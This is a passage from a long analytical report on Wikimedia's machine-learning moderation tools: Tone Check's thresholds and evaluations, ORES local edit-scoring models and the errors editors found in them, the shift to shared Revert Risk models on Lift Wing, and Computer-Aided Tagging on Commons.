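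The Foundation runs the model at a public web address, where programmers can send it a sentence and see the output. In the engineers' example, the model flagged the tone of "this is a great example of work" as a problem, with a probability of 0.882. The engineers had also wanted it to highlight the offending words, but the details field in the output was empty. A newcomer who gets a warning about a long paragraph has to guess which words caused it.

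The probability measures the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave, so a confident "no problem" also scores high. Johnson found the same ambiguity in gpt-oss-20B's scores when he tested the citation prompt. Tone Check avoids this because *ToneCheck.js*, the Wikimedia Foundation code that controls whether a warning appears, requires both a positive answer and a probability at or above the threshold, which is 0.8 by default.

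The tone check works in VisualEditor, on articles in English, French, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. It ignores text in quotation marks, because a quoted critic may be effusive. By default, only people with 100 edits or fewer get warnings. A warning card appears while they are writing and can appear again just before they publish. They can publish whether they revise the text and run the check again or decline and choose a reason, such as that the tone is appropriate or that they are unsure.

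Anyone who reads the code can also see that the program sends the model the new text and the article's title but leaves the field for the original text blank. The model therefore can't tell whether an edit made a passage better or worse, so a newcomer who partly tones down a gushing sentence may get the same warning as the person who wrote it.

### What a community can change

A volunteer called SCP-2000 prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to list what each wiki should be able to control. The list is in the Foundation's *Enable volunteers to explicitly configure how Tone Check behaves*, and its *BaseEditCheck.js* contains the settings that all its editing checks share. The table combines the two.

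| What a community might want to change | Can it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Yes | A number in the local settings; 0.8 unless someone changes it |
| Who gets warnings | Yes | By number of edits, or by whether the person has logged in |
| Kinds of article | Yes | By category, for example to leave out biographies |
| Parts of an article | Yes | By section heading |
| Individual articles | Indirectly | By excluding pages that carry a particular template |
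| Words the check should accept | No | |
| Silent mode, which tags edits without warning the writer | Not as an official option | |
| The model | No | |

A developer thought a plain list of excluded articles would be easy to build but "might quickly balloon out of control". The template method is tidier, and editors could use it to exclude articles on a bitter political dispute from the check.

The developer said the program could hold back exact phrases before they reached the model. Teaching the model a community's conventions would mean retraining it for that wiki, and the developer didn't think this was really doable. Portuguese editors can therefore make the check appear less often or limit it to complete beginners, but they can't teach it that a particular honorific is normal in Portuguese.

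Silent mode would suit a community that wants to help its patrollers without bothering newcomers. The developer considered it possible but "mostly a pain", and staff put the unfinished options in the backlog. The code includes a setting called "showAsCheck", which is off by default. Judging by its name, it might provide part of silent mode.

The Foundation already runs something similar for its own research. *Introduce an edit tag when peacock language is detected* (ppelberg, 2025) describes a hidden tag that the software adds when the model flags a new editor's text. The software does this on Wikipedias in all five languages, including those that have not turned on the warnings, so declining the warnings doesn't stop the model from scoring newcomers' text. The tag probably does newcomers no harm, but few editors will know about it unless they read developers' tickets.

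The instructions for local administrators have not kept up with the software. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Update the Edit_check/Configuration page*, an open, high-priority task, the manual still contains details "as of 2023". The task also includes the question of whether changing the settings really requires an interface administrator, one of the few editors trusted with a wiki's site-wide code, or whether any administrator can do it. The answer matters for small wikis, which may not have an interface administrator.

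### Moving the threshold

In this hypothetical case, four newcomers each add a sentence. The score in the second row comes from the engineers' example, and the other scores are invented.

| Sentence | Score | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is a breathtaking triumph of human genius | 0.96 | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| this is a great example of work | 0.88 | Warning | Warning | No warning |
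| The bridge remains much loved by local people | 0.63 | Warning | No warning | No warning |
| The bridge won the 1933 prize for best new structure | 0.71 | Warning | No warning | No warning |

If an administrator raises the threshold to 0.9, the tool stops warning about the "great example", a warning most editors would want to keep. If she lowers it to 0.6, the tool warns the third newcomer, who arguably deserves it, but also the fourth, who has only reported a fact. No threshold flags the third sentence without the fourth, because the model scored the fourth higher and changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

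The manual and the code also give different ranges for the threshold. A draft of the manual in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Document Tone Check model confidence threshold configurability on mediawiki.org* allows any number from 0 to 1, while a comment in the code puts the minimum at 0.5. The code comment makes more sense, because a model choosing between two answers should always be at least 50% confident in the one it picks. A threshold of 0.3 will therefore produce the same warnings as 0.5. An administrator would discover this only by comparing the manual with the code or by investigating why the warnings had not changed.

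### Volunteers grade the model

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Evaluate efficacy of Tone Check model output (internal review)* reports that staff labelled about 300 edits before asking volunteers for help. They found nothing they thought justified changing the model.

For the public review, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Invite volunteers to review Peacock language model (v1)* asked for at least three reviewers in each language and preferably five or more. Volunteers preferred Annotool, a website for labelling edits, over the other option, a spreadsheet. One asked for space to comment on each edit, and the staff agreed to add it. The Foundation planned to provide 100 recent edits in each language if three to five people reviewed them, or 150 if six or more did. Reviewers decided whether the new text in each edit had a tone problem.

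The first round covered the five languages in which the check now works. In July 2025 developers restricted the code to those languages so that the check would stop running in languages where nobody had tested it.

According to the draft manual, a threshold of 0.8 matches the volunteers' judgement 95% of the time. What this means depends on which edits the figure covers. If it covers only edits that the model scored at 0.8 or more, it is the tool's precision, and biased edits that scored 0.7 don't count against it. If it covers every edit in the sample, it counts false alarms and misses together. An administrator considering a lower threshold would need separate figures for false alarms and misses.

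The second round began in October 2025 and covered 15 more languages, including Arabic and Turkish. This time the staff had trouble with the test data. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Q1 FY2025-26 Goal* records that a colleague found some Hebrew samples that only added a reference and many Arabic ones that only added a category, which left no prose to judge for tone. The filters that removed such edits in the first round had apparently failed in these languages. Another person confirmed that Romanian also had the problem with references.

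An engineer cleaned the samples language by language, aiming for 150 edits in each, half of them flagged by the model. He found only 45 flagged edits in Latvian and 41 in Norwegian. Volunteers then reported problems in Dutch, German, Latvian and Polish. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Invite volunteers to review Tone language model (v2)* says that volunteers took part in all but one of the languages and that four languages needed a follow-up. For the follow-up, staff abandoned Annotool, which could display edits only by revision number, and went back to spreadsheets.

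Good agreement in this round would still need to be interpreted with caution. Half the edits in a typical sample were ones the model had flagged, a far higher share than patrollers see in practice, so the overall agreement rate may not hold for everyday editing. Where they could, the staff also picked edits the model was confident about, which left out many of the close calls. For the Dutch and German follow-up, they took examples from the data used to train and validate the model. A model usually does better on text it has already learned from, so this one may look readier for use in those two languages than it is.

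Scores in the same log vary so much by language that one threshold may not suit every wiki. Among the edits that the model flagged in the original samples, the average score was 0.59 in Arabic, 0.58 in Latvian and 0.82 in Italian, the only one of the 15 languages with an average above 0.8. If those samples are any guide, Latvian newcomers would almost never see a warning at the default setting, however promotional their writing. Latvian administrators could lower the threshold, but they would first need to know how often the model's less confident flags are correct in Latvian, and three volunteers reviewing 150 edits can give only a rough estimate.

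### The A/B test

In September 2025 the Foundation started an A/B test on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. Only the new editors in the test group got warnings. The hidden tag identified the control group's edits that would have triggered a warning, so analysts could compare them with the test group's edits that did.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* set out in advance how the team would respond to each result. The team would pause the rollout if the share of people finishing their edits fell by 20% or more, or if reverts or blocks increased. If newcomers wrote more neutrally but others kept reverting them, the team would investigate whether the detector was missing biased text. It would go ahead with the rollout if more edits were both free of biased language and still in place 48 hours later.

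The first half of that measure is partly circular, because it relies on the model to classify the published text as free of bias. A newcomer who swaps words until the card disappears counts as a success, even if the article still reads like an advertisement. Volunteers on English Wikipedia had similarly worried in June 2025 that the check could lead people to replace obvious words such as "iconic" with bias that is harder to spot. Reverts are a better measure, since the people who make them don't depend on the model.

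The Wikimedia Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* covers the first two weeks, from 8 to 22 September:

| Measure | Early result |
|---|---|
| Editing sessions with a warning | 421, or about 0.1% of all edit attempts |
| Published edits adding content that had a warning | 125 of 1,377 in the test group (9%) |
| People who finished their edit | 66.7% with warnings, 68.3% in the control group |
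| Published edits with at least one declined warning | 57% (64% on desktop, 39% on mobile) |
| Change in reverts compared with the control group | 5.3% lower on desktop, 19% lower on mobile |
| Replies from the model within one second | 97% |

The small drop in finished edits was far below the 20% limit. The fall in reverts is encouraging but is based on very few edits. The plan elsewhere lists revert rates of 13.8% for edits with one warning and 24.7% for edits with several. At those rates, editors would have reverted between 17 and 31 of the 125 edits, so a 5% reduction is one or two edits. The analyst said many of the findings needed more data.

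When editors revised their text after a warning, their edits were reverted about half as often as comparable edits in the control group. Some of that difference probably comes from the editors themselves, since people who take advice about tone are likely to be more careful about sources as well.

The 57% and the 95% agreement with volunteers can both be right, because experienced reviewers and newcomers have different ideas of what counts as promotional. The Foundation built the tool because of that difference. Some newcomers may also have declined because they were in a hurry or couldn't tell which word was the problem. The team added a plan to study their reasons.

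Because the analysis was written up in public, a colleague was able to catch at least one mistake. The report first gave the total number of edits as 13,777, and the colleague pointed out that this would make the share with a warning 0.9%, a tenth of the stated figure. The analyst corrected the total to 1,377.

The team also considered lowering the threshold, because the check reached only 9% of the relevant edits. It decided to wait because warnings were visible only on the three test wikis, and changing the threshold there partway through would have spoiled the experiment. That was the right choice for the research, but it shows that local control can conflict with a clean test. If administrators on French Wikipedia had used their power to change the threshold in October, they would have damaged the evidence everyone else was waiting for.

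The final analysis was due in December 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation then planned to tell volunteers on the three wikis about the findings and the available settings, and to turn the check on for all newcomers there in the week of 23 March 2026. According to the Foundation, by July it had turned the check on for these newcomers, but the task of doing the same on all wikis was still open. Given the Foundation's own rules for going ahead, its decision to do so suggests that the full results were favourable.

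The same model powers Revise Tone, which invites newcomers to improve promotional passages already in articles. Half of all users on its pilot wikis had access from 31 March 2026. In July, staff on Wikimedia Phabricator were preparing to end the experiment and planning to release the feature on more wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* would let administrators decide whether their wiki offers it.

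### Retraining the model

Editors' views on what tone is acceptable shift over time, so a model trained once will slowly go out of date. The engineers had built their first training data in notebooks, code documents they ran by hand for one wiki at a time. The notebooks also read from a copy of Wikipedia's edit history that the Foundation was phasing out. To make retraining easier, the engineers set out to turn this work into an automatic pipeline.

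First, a program generates examples from the edit history. It splits them into a training set, a validation set for checking progress during training, and a test set held back for the end, as engineers describe on Wikimedia Phabricator. Another program copies the examples to storage that the training machines can reach. The model trains on them, and the engineers plan to evaluate it afterwards. The last step copies the finished model to permanent storage, from which the Foundation can deploy it.

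Even this took some upkeep. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Merge tone-check pipeline DAGs into a single DAG for simplified orchestration*, the engineers first built three separate programs that all had to be active at once, then proposed merging them because they were awkward to manage. In autumn 2025 the part that generates examples worked only for English, an engineer noted on Wikimedia Phabricator, so adding a language still meant adapting the code.

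The retraining code is public, with instructions for running it on one's own computer. A programmer on Japanese Wikipedia could train a version on Japanese examples and see whether it did better. But Tone Check sends every request to the Foundation's copy of the model, so her version would not affect newcomers unless the Foundation adopted it.

Everyone else can influence the model by reporting its mistakes. In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Define how volunteers will discuss and provide feedback about Tone Check*, staff designed a route from the tag on an edit to a help page, and from there to a place for reporting false alarms or suggesting terms. One volunteer reviewer had hoped instead for a button beside each edit that would feed people's judgements into the next round of training. The Wikimedia Foundation's task for building a process like that, *Build Tone Check Model feedback-based retraining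 pipeline*, is still open.

### Writing the rule into a prompt

Administrators could change an LLM's prompt without waiting for a model to be retrained. Suppose editors on French Wikipedia agree that "renowned" is acceptable when a source uses the word. Somebody could add a sentence saying so to the prompt that afternoon. To change Tone Check, editors would have to apply the new rule for months, until enough of their decisions had entered the edit history, and the retrained model still might not pick up the pattern.

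The model might not follow the sentence, however. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested how well models apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy, using edits that Wikipedia editors had made to remove bias. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium classified edits as breaking the policy or not. Their accuracy was about 64% on a set where half the edits were biased, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

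The models also made different mistakes. GPT-3.5 flagged bias too often and Mistral-Medium too rarely, and these tendencies persisted when the researchers changed the prompt. Each model seemed to have learned its own standard of neutrality in training, and the policy text wasn't enough to replace it. If a community tuned its prompt to one model and the owner retired that model, the same prompt might produce twice as many warnings with a new one.

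In the second experiment, GPT-4 rewrote biased passages to make them neutral. In one version it received only instructions. In another it used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises its own draft against written principles and then revises it. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed, but it also changed a lot of text that they had left alone.

Crowdworkers then compared GPT-4's rewrites with the editors' versions without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent about 61% of the time. The researchers thought GPT-4 had sometimes applied the policy more faithfully than the editors had.

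Those ratings come from people who compared two versions of a passage and had no reason to open its sources. A Wikipedia editor also has to check that the smoother version still says what the source says. English Wikipedia now bans such rewrites but does not ban tools that only flag passages, and these models did badly at flagging. Flagging may be harder because it requires deciding where acceptable praise ends, whereas a request to rewrite a passage already implies that something is wrong with it.

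The paper appeared at the ICWSM conference in 2026, but the models it tested date from before mid-2024 and are now several generations old. Today's models follow long instructions far better, so the 64% is a poor estimate of how they would score.

Newer work has concentrated on rewriting. The prompt in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) gives a model a sentence and several excerpts from the neutrality policy. The model must use only those excerpts and may not add facts or viewpoints. It must explain in one sentence which guidance it applied, and return the original sentence unchanged if none fits. Each of these instructions addresses a known fault. Earlier models, for example, tended to change everything they were given. The explanation would also help an editor dispute the result.

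*TSM-Bench* (2026) mainly studies how to detect machine-written text on Wikipedia. To produce realistic examples, it uses two kinds of neutralising prompt. The short one instructs the model to make as few changes as possible and sets a word limit. The longer one quotes parts of the policy, including the advice to "prefer nonjudgmental language". That advice is sound for a person, but the hard part is deciding what counts as judgmental. Whether "much loved" is a judgement or a fact about local opinion depends on the source and on what editors have accepted in similar articles.

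### When to use a prompt and when to train

A prompt is better at handling exceptions that people can put into words. In a discussion of Tone Check's settings, one volunteer offered the Foundation the list of words to avoid from Wikivoyage, a sister travel guide. The volunteer admitted that "best" would cause false alarms in "Best Western" and "voted best chowder". A prompt could include those examples, and any editor could add more in any language. With a prompt, the model could also identify the offending phrase, which Tone Check can't do. Communities with little training data, such as the Latvian one, could start using a prompt immediately.

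A trained classifier does better where editors can recognize a problem but have never managed to write a rule for it. It learns from thousands of old reverts, which reflect that knowledge as well as the prejudices of the people who made them. The classifier also needs little enough computing power to run on every paragraph a newcomer writes, and it nearly always answers within a second. Because it produces a score, administrators can adjust it by changing a single number.

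In languages with plenty of examples, a small classifier is probably still better than a prompt for checking newcomers' edits as they type. The case for prompts is strongest in languages where the classifier is weak. A community could try one without much risk, because the volunteers who graded Tone Check have already done most of the work of building a test. It should first remove the graded edits that only add a category, and include some close calls. It could then run its draft prompt on the same edits, count how often the answers match the volunteers', and compare that with the classifier's result.

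## ORES: open edit-scoring models and errors found by local editors

A programmer who retrains Tone Check on Japanese examples can't deploy her version to newcomers. ORES (Objective Revision Evaluation Service), an older Wikimedia Foundation service, gave language editions more say. It went online in July 2015 and scored new edits by how likely they were to damage an article. A wiki could request its own model, trained on its editors' judgements. The code, the training data and the discussions about them were public.

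The fullest account of the service is *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019). Halfaker led the team that built it, so the paper is partly an insider's view of its successes. Patrollers wanted scores to reduce their workload. Editors were saving about 290,000 edits a day across all the Wikipedias, which would have taken 483 hours to check at ten a minute. A reasonably good model can cut this to 48 hours by setting aside 90% of the edits, while keeping almost all the blatant vandalism in the pile for review.

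Edit-scoring models existed before ORES, but in Wikipedia's first 15 years only three projects scored edits as they came in, and all three started with English. Halfaker, とある白い猫 and He7d3r (2015) pointed out in *Revision scoring as a service* how much expertise a tool's developer needed. The code and data behind the earlier models had been open too, but few people built on them. Once ORES supplied the servers and a team that answered requests, the number of models grew to 110, in 44 languages, though some of these rated whole articles instead of edits. The comparison gives little reason to expect open code to spread by itself.

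### How a wiki got its own model

A volunteer first opened a public ticket, and the ORES team asked how people on that wiki judged edits or articles. For an edit-scoring model, volunteers then labelled a sample of edits in an interface called Wiki Labels, which hid each edit's author so that labellers couldn't mark an edit down because its author was new.

The form had separate questions about whether an edit was damaging and whether its author meant well. Patrollers had asked for this distinction because they wanted to block vandals but explain the rules to clumsy beginners. The team therefore built two models, "damaging" and "goodfaith".

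Next, engineers turned each edit into a list of numbers, called features. These included whether the editor had an account and how many words matched a list of informal language. Local volunteers helped with the features for their language. For a model that rated articles, a Portuguese editor, He7d3r, contributed features based on a list of exaggerated words such as "brilhante". For English, the training program then combined 700 small decision trees into a classifier that used the features to estimate the probability that an edit was damaging.

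Anyone could download the code and rebuild a model with one command, starting from the labels. They could also request an edit's score without asking permission and use it in a patrolling tool or a bot.

The team published test results with each model. The English damage model was tested on 19,445 edits, of which 743 counted as damaging. Its yes-or-no predictions caught about 55% of the damaging edits (recall), and 34% of the edits it flagged were damaging (precision). A developer who wanted higher recall could query ORES for the threshold that caught at least 75% of damaging edits while leaving patrollers the fewest edits to read. That threshold was about 0.3. Patrollers using it could skip 88% of edits, but only a little over a fifth of the edits they read would be damaging.

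The team still had to approve every model. It never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers at once, and it usually worked on no more than two requests at a time.

### The Italian "ha" and other errors

Italian Wikipedia was one of the first after English to get a damage model. Rotpunkt, the volunteer who had requested it, set up a wiki page where patrollers could report its mistakes. Within hours they had begun sorting the false positives under headings such as "correzioni verbo avere" (corrections to the verb "to have").

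In Italian, "ha" means "has". The developers had put it on the list of informal words because vandals on many wikis type English laughter into articles. ORES was therefore more likely to classify an Italian editor's verb correction as vandalism. The developers removed "ha" from the Italian list, kept "hahaha", and released a new model. Halfaker and Geiger report clear improvements, though they give no figures.

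The list was public, so any Italian speaker who read it could have spotted the problem, but the patrollers found it by collecting the model's mistakes. The page for complaints and a developer who read it mattered more here than the public code.

Another early complaint was that ORES was biased against people who edit without an account. To investigate, the team used an ORES feature that let anyone change one fact about an edit and request a new score. In one example, an edit had a 6.1% probability of being damaging if its author had an account and 8.8% if not. The team ran this test on a set of edits with both its existing type of model and gradient boosting, the tree-based method it was considering. When the team labelled every author as anonymous, the existing type flagged nearly all the edits. Gradient boosting could still separate good edits from damaging ones, so the team switched to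 it.

On Basque Wikipedia, a volunteer noticed after a year that the article quality model gave too much weight to category links. The team removed those features and retrained the model. Editors said the new version matched their idea of quality better, although its test scores fell slightly and a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have rejected the change.

Sometimes the fault lay in a tool that used the model's scores. After Spanish Wikipedia got its damage model, a volunteer released PatruBOT, which automatically reverted every edit whose damage score exceeded a threshold that was set far too low. Confused editors asked the ORES team why ORES was rejecting their edits, and the team didn't know what was happening until someone mentioned the bot. Spanish editors listed its errors on wiki pages and agreed that it should stop, and a local administrator blocked its account. A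 successor called SeroBOT took over in 2018 with a higher threshold.

The Spanish editors did all this without the ORES team's help and without machine-learning vocabulary. Their power came from an ordinary rule that administrators can block a misbehaving bot. Dutch editors were similarly wary of a model for rating articles, but they agreed to a trial after learning that it would be an optional add-on under their control.

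### ORES-Inspect and the difficulty of auditing

In these cases, someone like Rotpunkt had to turn scattered complaints into evidence. Levonian, Hagen and colleagues (2024) write in *ORES-Inspect* that most feedback on Wikipedia's models comes from editors who notice one bad prediction while doing something else. They built a website to help editors find out whether a mistake is part of a pattern.

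Suppose an editor suspects that ORES is too harsh on newcomers who write about LGBT history. She filters the edits by topic and type of editor, then chooses "Unexpected Consensus", which shows edits that ORES scored as damaging but that nobody reverted within a year. She reads each edit and records whether she would have reverted it. The site counts how often she disagrees with ORES, and she can repeat the process with edits by experienced editors and compare the results. A second list, "Unexpected Reverts", shows edits that ORES did not score as damaging but that other editors reverted, where she can look for vandalism the model missed.

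Levonian and colleagues tried the site themselves and report that it helped them see where their own opinions differed from consensus. They had not yet done their planned interviews with other editors, so the paper is better evidence of what an audit involves than of how many people would do one.

They identify three obstacles: finding the relevant errors, establishing that they form a pattern, and persuading the developers to fix them. The site helps with the first two. Publishing the code makes this work possible but doesn't remove any of the obstacles. The site's 35.6 million edits to English Wikipedia are all from 2019, because the historical scores end that year, and the Foundation was already replacing ORES by the time the paper appeared.

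Both lists also leave out any good edit that ORES flagged and an editor then wrongly reverted. The revert matches the flag, so the flag looks correct. This gap probably matters, because flags seem to influence patrollers a great deal.

### What a flag does to an edit

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) measured that influence on 23 Wikipedias between January 2019 and March 2020. On those wikis, the list of recent changes showed coloured marks beside edits that ORES scored above certain thresholds. The labels were "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" and "very likely damaging".

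Patrollers revert flagged edits more often, but flagged edits are also worse on average. To separate the effect of the flag from that of edit quality, the researchers compared edits that scored up to 0.03 above a flagging threshold with edits that scored up to 0.03 below it. These should be almost equally good, so a jump in reverts at the threshold is probably due to the flag. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

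The jumps were large. At the lowest threshold, the chance that someone would revert an edit within 48 hours rose from under 6% to about 17%. At the middle one it rose from about 25% to 47%. The researchers also compared types of editor:

| Flag | Type of editor | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
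| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Account, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

When edits weren't flagged, patrollers were much more suspicious of people without accounts than of registered editors, but flags narrowed that gap. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that flags draw attention to bad edits by registered users that patrollers would otherwise let through. This improves fairness only in a limited sense, because people without accounts also had more of their edits reverted than before. The gap narrowed because reverts of registered editors rose faster.

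At the highest threshold, however, the flag had a larger effect on people without accounts, though this result is harder to interpret because bots on some wikis revert automatically at that level. At the lowest threshold, the flag also had a larger effect on editors without a user page, or profile, who are often new. The last two rows of the table show that it more than tripled their chance of a revert and nearly doubled the chance for editors with a page.

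The researchers also checked how often a third editor undid the revert, a sign that the revert was a mistake. For edits by people without accounts, the share of reverts undone was slightly lower when the edit was flagged, falling from 3.1% to 2.8% at the middle threshold and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the top one. So the additional reverts were probably not careless on the whole. But this measure misses bad reverts that no third editor notices, and few people check what happens to a stranger's edit.

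A revert is therefore partly a record of what an earlier model flagged. That matters because the Foundation's newer models learn from reverts.

### The move to Lift Wing

In 2023 the Foundation began moving tools from ORES to Lift Wing, a newer system for hosting models, which now also runs language models. It planned to redirect ORES's web address on 25 September to a stand-in that would pass requests to Lift Wing, and hoped nobody would need the old address by January 2024. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Migrate Finnish Wikipedias VakauttajaBot to Lift Wing* contains the message to bot owners. All the old models were available on Lift Wing, but the Foundation also offered "Revert Risk" models as a more precise replacement.

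The Foundation left the old local models running but stopped retraining them, and put its effort into models that many languages share. It made this choice separately from the change of servers, which did not require anyone to give up local models.

*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these, the 47-language project mentioned earlier. The project aimed to fix ORES's limited language coverage, its bias against new and unregistered users, and its fixed word lists, which ignore context and take a lot of work to write for each language. The new system uses a multilingual version of BERT to analyse the words an edit adds, removes or changes. A second model combines the results with other information, such as the size of the edit, to estimate how likely the edit is to be reverted. Because the system takes context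 into account, it should have less trouble with the Italian "ha".

The training data came from six months of edit history, so nobody had to label it. The researchers removed edit wars because good edits often get reverted in them. They also trained one version only on edits by people without accounts, so that it couldn't learn to score their edits as worse than those of registered users. They report that their model was more accurate and less biased than ORES.

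The Foundation also has a "language-agnostic" model, which it can offer to every Wikipedia. According to its model card, *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, the model is designed to detect edits that others might revert, whether or not the editor meant well. Patrollers therefore can't use its score to find well-meaning beginners to help.

### What became cheaper, and what editors lost

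In September 2023 the two sides argued about this on a public mailing list. Chris, from the Foundation's machine-learning team, described what the team had learned from Add-A-Link, which suggests links to editors and for which it had trained more than 300 separate models. If every new feature needed one for each of about 330 wikis, the team would soon have over 3,000 to look after. Even after several years, ORES's local models had reached only about 33 wikis. (The count of 44 languages is probably higher because it includes other kinds of model.)

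His colleague Luca Toscano added that most of the damaging and goodfaith models were trained on years-old data and that nobody had ever retrained them. He said there were "several hundreds" to maintain. Two models for each of 33 wikis would be only 66, so he may have had full coverage in mind. A small team can keep one model current much more easily than 66, especially when the training data doesn't depend on volunteers labeling thousands of edits. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, giving lower infrastructure costs as one reason for using a single multilingual model.

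Halfaker, who had left the Foundation, objected that a revert is a poor sign of damage and that patrollers need to tell vandals from people who have made a mistake. In his preliminary results, Revert Risk did significantly worse than the old models for patrolling English Wikipedia. He asked whether the community had discussed the change. Toscano didn't point to a discussion, but replied that the tool owners who had switched were very happy and that hardly anyone had asked about the old models in almost two years.

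Halfaker's results and those of Trokhymovych and colleagues don't necessarily conflict. Halfaker may have tested a different Revert Risk model, and Trokhymovych and colleagues scored theirs on how well it predicted reverts, which it was trained to do. ORES was trained to predict volunteers' labels, so that test put it at a disadvantage. A fairer test would use new edits that editors had labelled without knowing who made them.

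The stand-in for ORES also no longer let users choose a threshold by goal, or change one fact about an edit to see how the score moved. Toscano explained that the logs showed nobody relying on these features, and offered to restore anything with a good use case. That is sensible for a small team, but logs are a bad guide to the value of an auditing feature, because few people run that kind of test in an average month. The ORES team had needed to change single facts about edits to confirm the bias against people without accounts.

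Public documentation has also fallen behind. According to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, a Foundation page still described ORES as hosting about 110 models long after the move, so an editor who wanted to audit the current system could start by reading about the old one.

### One threshold or many

The shared model also needs a threshold on every wiki, and in early 2024 the Foundation planned to use 0.95 for all of them. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, one participant notes that a separate threshold for each wiki would be easy to calculate but could be hard to maintain.

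By late 2025 staff had calculated them anyway, for more than 200 wikis without the older models. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* lists, for each wiki, the score at which the model would flag 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. The results range from 0.01 on Cebuano Wikipedia to 0.97 on Dinka. The published counts also give the recall and precision, treating a revert as the right answer:

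| Wikipedia | Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 0.35 | 97% | 23% |
| German | 0.56 | 80% | 18% |
| Japanese | 0.78 | 56% | 9% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 30% | 14% |
| Urdu | 0.26 | 80% | 1% |

A single threshold of 0.95 would have made the filter nearly useless in Lithuanian, where few edits score that high, while still flagging many good edits in Malay. Separate thresholds solve that problem, but even with them the model finds almost all the reverted edits in Lithuanian and fewer than a third of those in Malay.

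The very low figure for Urdu, 1%, may be partly a fault of the measure. Editors there reverted only about one edit in 500, and if few people are patrolling, some of the flagged edits may be vandalism that nobody has noticed. The smallest wikis have too few edits for the numbers to mean much. Pali Wikipedia had 92 usable edits in just over a year. Editors reverted three of them, and the model caught none of the three.

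Because the list is public, a local editor can check her wiki's entry. Nine wikis, including Walloon, Guarani and Lingala, have the same threshold, 0.613, which seems unlikely to be chance, and an editor might ask why. But staff chose the 15% for every wiki, and they put the plots showing the other possible trade-offs in a folder that only Foundation staff can open. Under ORES, a Malay programmer with a local model could have asked for a different trade-off herself.

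### One model per wiki or one for all

The case for local models is strongest where a community's idea of a bad edit differs from that of other communities. With local models, volunteers decided what counted as damage, and fixing the Italian model didn't risk breaking the Polish one. If the shared model has a similar fault in one language, editors may not be able to fix it by deleting a word from a list, and retraining the model could change the scores in every other language.

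A shared model can still account for local differences. Samuel Klein asked on the mailing list whether one general model, given the name of the wiki, would do as well as many separate ones. Trokhymovych and colleagues' system takes the page's language into account, so it can learn some local habits from reverts, but not distinctions that reverts don't record, such as whether the editor meant well.

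Reliability is a weak argument for either side. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, an incident in February 2026 disabled the filters for recent changes and made a model for the editing checks unreachable. But ORES ran all its local models on one central service, so a failure there could also have affected many wikis at once.

Coverage seems to me the wrong thing to give up, and most language editions never had a local model to lose.

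For wikis without a local model, a mediocre shared filter is probably better than none. The roughly 33 wikis that had one lost more, because their editors had already done the labelling and a retrained local model might still work better for them than the shared filter.

Those wikis may not have to choose, because Chris wrote that the Foundation wanted to host models that communities built themselves, once it worked out details such as how to establish local consensus and review the human rights risks. But a wiki would have to supply a finished model, whereas under ORES volunteers could contribute labels and their knowledge of the language while the Foundation's team did most of the programming.

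## Test sets built by editors: Wikibench and WikiAnnotate

Wikibench and WikiAnnotate are research projects that collect editors' judgements so that people can test AI tools against them. An earlier tool on Wikimedia Commons had problems partly because nobody had settled what a right answer was. The volunteers who labelled edits for ORES worked alone, and the newer Revert Risk models are trained on reverts, so editors did not first agree on the right answers for either.

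### Computer-Aided Tagging

Commons holds more than 118 million media files. Volunteers sort them into categories, mostly in English, which makes images harder to find for people who search in other languages. In 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation began a project to also describe files with structured data. A "depicts" statement links an image to an item in Wikidata, and because the item has names in many languages, a label that a German contributor adds can also appear in Japanese. Bayer quotes an earlier study that found the project made little progress because many contributors didn't know about it or didn't care.

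The Foundation built Computer-Aided Tagging to get more of these statements written. Google's Cloud Vision service analysed only the pixels of each image, not its title, description or categories, and returned labels. The tool matched these labels to Wikidata items, showed them to a contributor, and saved only those the contributor accepted and published. The tool stopped running in September 2023.

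Yu and McDonald (2026), in *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons*, traced the tool's failure to seven problems, all listed in the table. The 595 comments they analysed came from 160 people, and most of the 16 people they interviewed were veterans. They couldn't reach people who had given up on Commons after a bad experience with the tool, so the study offers less evidence about newcomers. The table's last column goes beyond the study, which didn't examine whether a public model would have helped.

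| Problem | Example | Would a public model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation and editors wanted different things | Editors wanted to find rare educational images and feared a generic stock photo library | No |
| "Depicts" had no clear definition | Someone labelled a photo of a tree "Seattle" | No |
| Newcomers applied labels badly | A user confirmed "green" for a picture of the countryside | No |
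| The tool ignored categories | Volunteers had already recorded places, dates and names there | A little, if programmers had added them |
| The task was too broad | One general model labelled everything | Partly, if specialists had trained narrower ones |
| Editors couldn't evaluate suggestions together | One person made each decision alone | No |
| Search made little use of the labels | It didn't exploit the fact that a beagle is a dog | No |

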